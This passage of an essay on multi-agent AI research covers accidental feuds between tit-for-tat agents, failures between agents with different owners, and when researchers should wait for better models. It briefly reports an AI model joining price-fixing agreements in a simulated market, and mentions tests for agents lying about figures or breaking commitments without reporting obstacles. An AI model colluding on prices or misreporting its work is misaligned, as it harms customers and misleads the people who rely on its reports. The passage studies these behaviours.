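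Real agents can do more than cooperate or defect. B could ask A what happened in round 2, and a believable answer would prevent the feud. The danger is greater when an agent has committed itself to retaliating automatically. Hammond and colleagues warn that such commitments can turn a false alarm into a disaster, and describe an automated US missile defense system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it.

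### Whether companies will solve the problem first

Unreliable agents lose customers, so companies have a strong reason to fix them. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra quotes a trading firm that says the model's code needs less rework, and a legal software company that praises the model for spotting unsupported assumptions. Project Vend went from losing money to mostly profitable weeks within the year. If such improvement continues, studies of how often agents forget their commitments could be out of date soon after they appear. Studies of how partners respond to a lapse should last longer, because a lapse starts the same feud between tit-for-tat players however rare lapses become.

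But companies may fix the failures of single agents well before they fix failures between agents with different owners. A company can test its own agent thousands of times, but it can't repair its customers' or suppliers' agents. In one of Hammond and colleagues' experiments, one driving model had learned to move right for emergency vehicles and another had learned to move left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. A company that tested either model alone against its own country's rules might have found nothing wrong. The experiment shows only that such failures are possible, because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules.

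Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, tested newer models on a more ordinary task. Agents representing a professor and up to seven teaching assistants had to agree on a time for a staff meeting. All the agents were honest, and a single agent with everyone's calendar could have found a time. In one setup, the professor's agent typically ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the others on GPT-5.4, and the agents kept a separate memory for each conversation. They failed in all ten runs at every group size with three or more assistants. The professor's agent could not combine the assistants' replies, and in some runs different assistants received different times.

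When each agent instead used one memory for all its conversations, success with seven assistants rose from 0% to 90%. This is some evidence against the idea that companies will neglect such failures. The failure occurred between agents of different owners, but much of the remedy was in how each owner set up its own agent. Similarly, one player in the tit-for-tat game can restore most of the cooperation alone by forgiving.

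Other problems required shared rules. In a group chat, agents began writing replies before they had seen the latest messages, so proposals kept changing without agreement. No single owner can decide when each agent should speak, so Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", a shared layer of software that would confirm identities, deliver messages in order and enforce norms for conversation. They expect better models and memory to help honest agents, but they doubt that training one model to communicate well is enough when each owner chooses a different model and scaffold.

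Hammond and colleagues partly support both sides. They expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination between agents that share a goal, but warn that greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. An accidental feud falls between these cases. It starts with an error that a more capable agent might avoid, but continues because each agent protects its own interests.

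Researchers could compare the two rates of progress by repeating the scheduling task with each model generation, using both a single agent that holds every calendar and separate agents. If both failure rates fall at a similar pace, companies are probably solving the two problems together. If the separate agents keep failing long after the single agent has stopped, failures between agents with different owners deserve separate study. Ten runs per setup are too few to measure such a trend, so the comparison would need many more.

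Laboratory tests can't show how often these failures occur in business. Measuring that would take records of real dealings between agents with different owners. The records would need to show what each agent promised, whether the promise was still in its context window when the agent broke it, and whether the agent reported any obstacle. They would also need to show what the partner did next, since a lapse does far less harm if the partner forgives it than if it leads to repeated retaliation.

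## When it pays to wait for better models

In 1999, five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when it is quicker to start a long calculation late. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job takes T months on today's computer, it takes T × 2^(−s/18) months on one that goes on sale s months from now. The total time, including the wait, is

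total time = s + T × 2^(−s/18)

At first, each month of waiting shortens the calculation by about T × (ln 2)/18 months. Waiting therefore saves time only if T exceeds 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. For a longer job, the best time to buy the computer is when a new machine would need about 26 months. For a 41.2-month job, the best wait is a year. The job would then finish after a total of 38 months, about three months sooner than if it had started at once.

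For any other doubling time d, the threshold is d/ln 2, which is about ten months if d is seven months and about five months if d is 3.6 months. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* extends the argument to research in general, if a much more efficient way of doing it is coming and the results have no immediate use. The second condition excludes much safety research.

### From computing speed to run length

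A slow computer finishes in the end, but an agent that has lost track of an agreement in round 200 doesn't become informative by continuing to round 3,200. For coherence limits, the question is when the run becomes possible at all. If the limit doubles every d months, it grows by a factor k in

waiting time = d × log₂ k

| What the researcher needs | Doublings | Wait if d = 3.6 months | Wait if d = 7 months |
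|---|---|---|---|
| Runs 16 times as long | 4.0 | 14 months | 28 months |
| Ten agents instead of one | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 99% of runs coherent instead of 50% | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |
| All three | 13.4 | 48 months | 94 months |

The second and third rows use the simple error model, in which the slip rate must fall tenfold for ten agents and 69-fold for 99% reliability. A researcher who starts waiting in December 2026 for runs 16 times as long would get them in February 2028 at the faster pace and in April 2029 at the slower one.

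The two paces are METR's recent and original doubling times for software tasks. Applying them to simulated societies is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody seems to have measured how fast coherence limits in such societies rise.

The third row is especially uncertain, because Ord no longer accepts a constant error rate and now slightly prefers a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^c), with c at about 0.6 for AI agents. On that curve, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/69, so closing the gap takes 10.2 doublings, or 37 months at the faster pace instead of 22. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better, and its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull one, which would shorten the wait by 16 months. The existing data won't settle which curve is right, because METR had too few tasks to measure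 horizons confidently even at 95%, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports.

A pilot of the society itself is a better guide. Mittal similarly advises companies to measure reliability per step on their own tasks and to plan for shorter runs than a constant error rate would allow. Prompt length matters too. In Zhao's experiments, longer lists seemed to lower accuracy even though they added only 144 tokens for one model. Someone planning 5,000 rounds should give the agents in a 50-round pilot the same long rule book and records that they would have later. If these agents make errors more often than agents with short prompts, the wait will be longer than the first estimate.

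### If the trend or the target moves

*Simulations* (2012) applies the same waiting rule to scientific simulations but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. The trend for AI models could also fail, or it could speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 3.6-month figure probably already includes some of that acceleration. The company data Naam collected suggest slower progress in everyday work. A 16-fold gap would close in seven months if the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, and in four years if it rose to a year.

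A researcher can find out fairly soon which pace applies. Over six months, the coherence limit should grow about 3.2-fold at the faster pace and 1.8-fold at the slower one. To tell these apart, the researcher needs several dozen slips in the first pilot, which may be expensive if agents rarely slip. A harder version of the society would produce more slips for the same money, but agents' reliability in that version may improve at a different rate.

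Researchers may also want longer runs as they wait. If the length they want doubles every year, the gap shrinks by only 1/d − 1/12 doublings a month, where d is the models' doubling time in months. A 16-fold gap then takes 21 months to close at the faster pace instead of 14, and 67 months at the slower pace instead of 28. If the desired length grows as fast as the models improve, the gap never closes. *Simulations* notes that records for the largest or longest simulation are soon broken and usually have little scientific impact. Researchers should therefore choose a run length based on the process under study and keep it fixed while they wait.

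### What a researcher gains by starting early

A researcher who spends the wait on small experiments will be better prepared for the large one than a researcher who follows Gottbrath and colleagues' suggestion and spends it at the beach. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, offers a way to value that preparation. In Tewari's model, a firm can adopt AI fully now, run a pilot, or wait to see how good the technology becomes. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more, on average, than the pilot costs.

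The same reasoning applies to a research budget. Suppose a long study costs $20,000, its results will be worth $30,000 if models improve a lot and $10,000 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A researcher who waits will run the study only in the good case, for a gain of $10,000, so waiting is worth $5,000 on average. If experience from a pilot would make the results worth 50% more, the gain in the good case rises to $25,000, while in the bad case the study is still not worth running. The average gain becomes $12,500, so a pilot pays for itself if it costs less than $7,500. Affonso's whole comparison of 25 models cost about a quarter of that $7,500.

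Tewari also finds that committing fully at an early stage is more attractive when the system can incorporate later improvements. In a simulated society, researchers can allow for this by keeping the rules, event log and memory questions separate from the model, so that they can replace the model without rebuilding the experiment.

Some measurements cannot be made later because the models are no longer available. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly for this reason. It had tested two models on the new tasks shortly before their developers withdrew them. Anyone who waits until 2029 to study how cooperation has changed since 2026 may find that the leading models of 2026 are gone, and would then have to rely on whatever tests others had already run. The risk is smaller for open models, because researchers can keep copies.

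Cost is a better reason to wait. Ten agents playing 5,000 rounds take 50,000 turns. A year of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If a turn costs about as much as a message, one run would cost roughly $870 to $1,700, and forty runs would cost $35,000 to $69,000. A researcher who could afford only a few runs today might do better to wait for lower prices, even if the agents were already coherent enough.

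### Arguments for leaving safety research until later

Ord considered the timing of research in a 2014 essay on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. The main reason to delay is that people working on a distant problem may choose the wrong risk or approach, do what others would have done anyway, or struggle without tools that arrive later. Ord thought specific research could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much if done now instead of later. But he thought work that improves the direction of a field or brings in more people could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early. Early training is also useful for longer, and some research needs an early start because its stages must happen in order.

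By this reasoning, early work should go toward learning to tell a lapse from a defection rather than toward a precise study of how the models of 2026 share fish. Ord later added an argument from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some specific work early too. If a danger arrives sooner than people expect, few of them will have worked on it by then, so each piece of early work will have made more difference.

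A stronger argument for delay is that most of the safety research that matters will happen at "crunch time", when AI itself can do much of it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* concedes that this argument has some logic but suggests that it may merely reflect a lack of ideas about what to do now. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more substantial reply, arguing that rapid progress will force people to make consequential decisions that are hard to reverse, and that they can't always leave these to future AI systems. For example, a government that decides in 2027 whether agents may sign binding contracts for their owners will have to use the evidence available then, even if better experiments are run in 2029.

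*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such a deadline formally. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. Waiting has advantages, since later safety research may be more productive and its results have less time to lose their value. But it leaves earlier systems unprotected, and a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling. In Gan's main scenario, the lab has at most 30 months and needs at least 17 of them for safety research, even if it uses all its computing power for that research. If the lab did no safety research for the first 13 months, the regulator could therefore not keep both promises. The numbers come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The latest start date depends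 on these estimates, but any job with a minimum duration and a fixed deadline has one.

### How long different findings last

Findings about a model's cooperation rate go out of date fastest. Claude Opus 5 joined price agreements in the Arena, but Andon Labs reported two months later that Opus 5.5 rejected them. A researcher who took six months to write up the first result would have published a finding about a replaced model. Other traits may be steadier. In Affonso's games, an index of competitiveness varied only from 0.28 to 0.38 across the 25 models, while an index of trust varied from 0.03 to 0.66. A trait shared by seven developers' models is less likely to vanish with the next release, although agreement between models is not the same as stability over time.

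A failure mechanism lasts as long as its cause. Self-conditioning, in which a model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes, disappeared in reasoning models. Two tit-for-tat players can still feud after an accidental defection, whatever their ability, because the feud comes from their strategies. Before studying a mechanism, a researcher can ask whether it would still operate if every agent had a perfect memory. If so, better models will at most make it rarer.

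Measurement methods can remain useful through many generations of models, but their tasks need replacing. METR has kept its definition of a time horizon since March 2025 while replacing and adding tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Affonso designed the set of 38 games so that researchers could repeat it with new models. Andon Labs tests for a lie by checking whether the true figure was in the model's context window. This test should last longer still, because it doesn't depend on task difficulty.

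Results about incentives are partly mathematical, and better models won't change the mathematics. For example, making one of two tit-for-tat players forgiving will still restore most of their cooperation. But models can differ in whether they respond to incentives as the theory assumes. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, often kept cooperating in the final round. A finding that contracts restore cooperation should hold for any agent that acts to get the payment, but researchers need to check it again with models that behave differently.

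### Matching the response to the question

Waiting makes most sense for a study of how norms form over thousands of rounds. Suppose all ten agents in such a study must stay coherent for 5,000 rounds in 95% of runs. If each agent loses coherence once in 10,000 rounds today, the longest run that meets this requirement is 51 rounds, so the limit must grow 98-fold. That takes 6.6 doublings, or 24 months at the faster pace and 46 at the slower one. A scaffold that stored every promise would shorten the wait, but it would also replace part of the process the researcher wants to observe.

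If the researcher accepts a 50% chance of a coherent run instead of 95%, the wait drops to 10 to 20 months, but about half the runs would then contain an incoherent agent, and discarding them could bias the results. While waiting, the researcher can repeat a short pilot with each model generation, keep the full logs, and write down in advance the slip rate at which the long experiment will begin. That rate can hardly be confirmed beforehand, because doing so would take about as many full-length runs as the experiment itself. A sensible compromise is to start with a few long runs and add the rest only if the agents still answer questions about old agreements correctly.

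Evaluators should not wait for better models when assessing the safety of a current product. An ordering agent that makes 1,000 commitments a month and breaks one in a hundred would break 140 in the 14 months it might take for a model with a 16-fold longer limit to arrive, and a study done then would be about a different product. Evaluators should test the agent now, with its actual model, scaffold and instructions, and count its lapses as results instead of removing them. The findings may be obsolete in a year, but by then the decision they inform will be too. The company needs a new test after an upgrade, particularly if customers respond by giving the agent longer jobs.

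Researchers can compare punishment rules using current models if they design the experiment around the models' coherence limits. They could compare fines with temporary exclusion from a shared fishery in runs of 50 rounds, and include the quota and the correct fish stock in every prompt. Both versions could start from the same saved states, and separate copies of the agents could answer memory questions. A moderate number of lapses would do little harm to the comparison if the number were similar under both rules. As models change, the difference between the rules should also hold up longer than the cooperation rate measured under either one, particularly if the difference appears in models from several developers.

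The ranking of the rules may depend on the length of the run, since punishing reduces payoffs immediately and its benefits come later. The researcher can check this by comparing results after 15, 30 and 50 rounds. If exclusion is still gaining on fines at round 50, the researcher can publish the short-run ranking but will need agents that stay coherent for longer to determine the long-run ranking.
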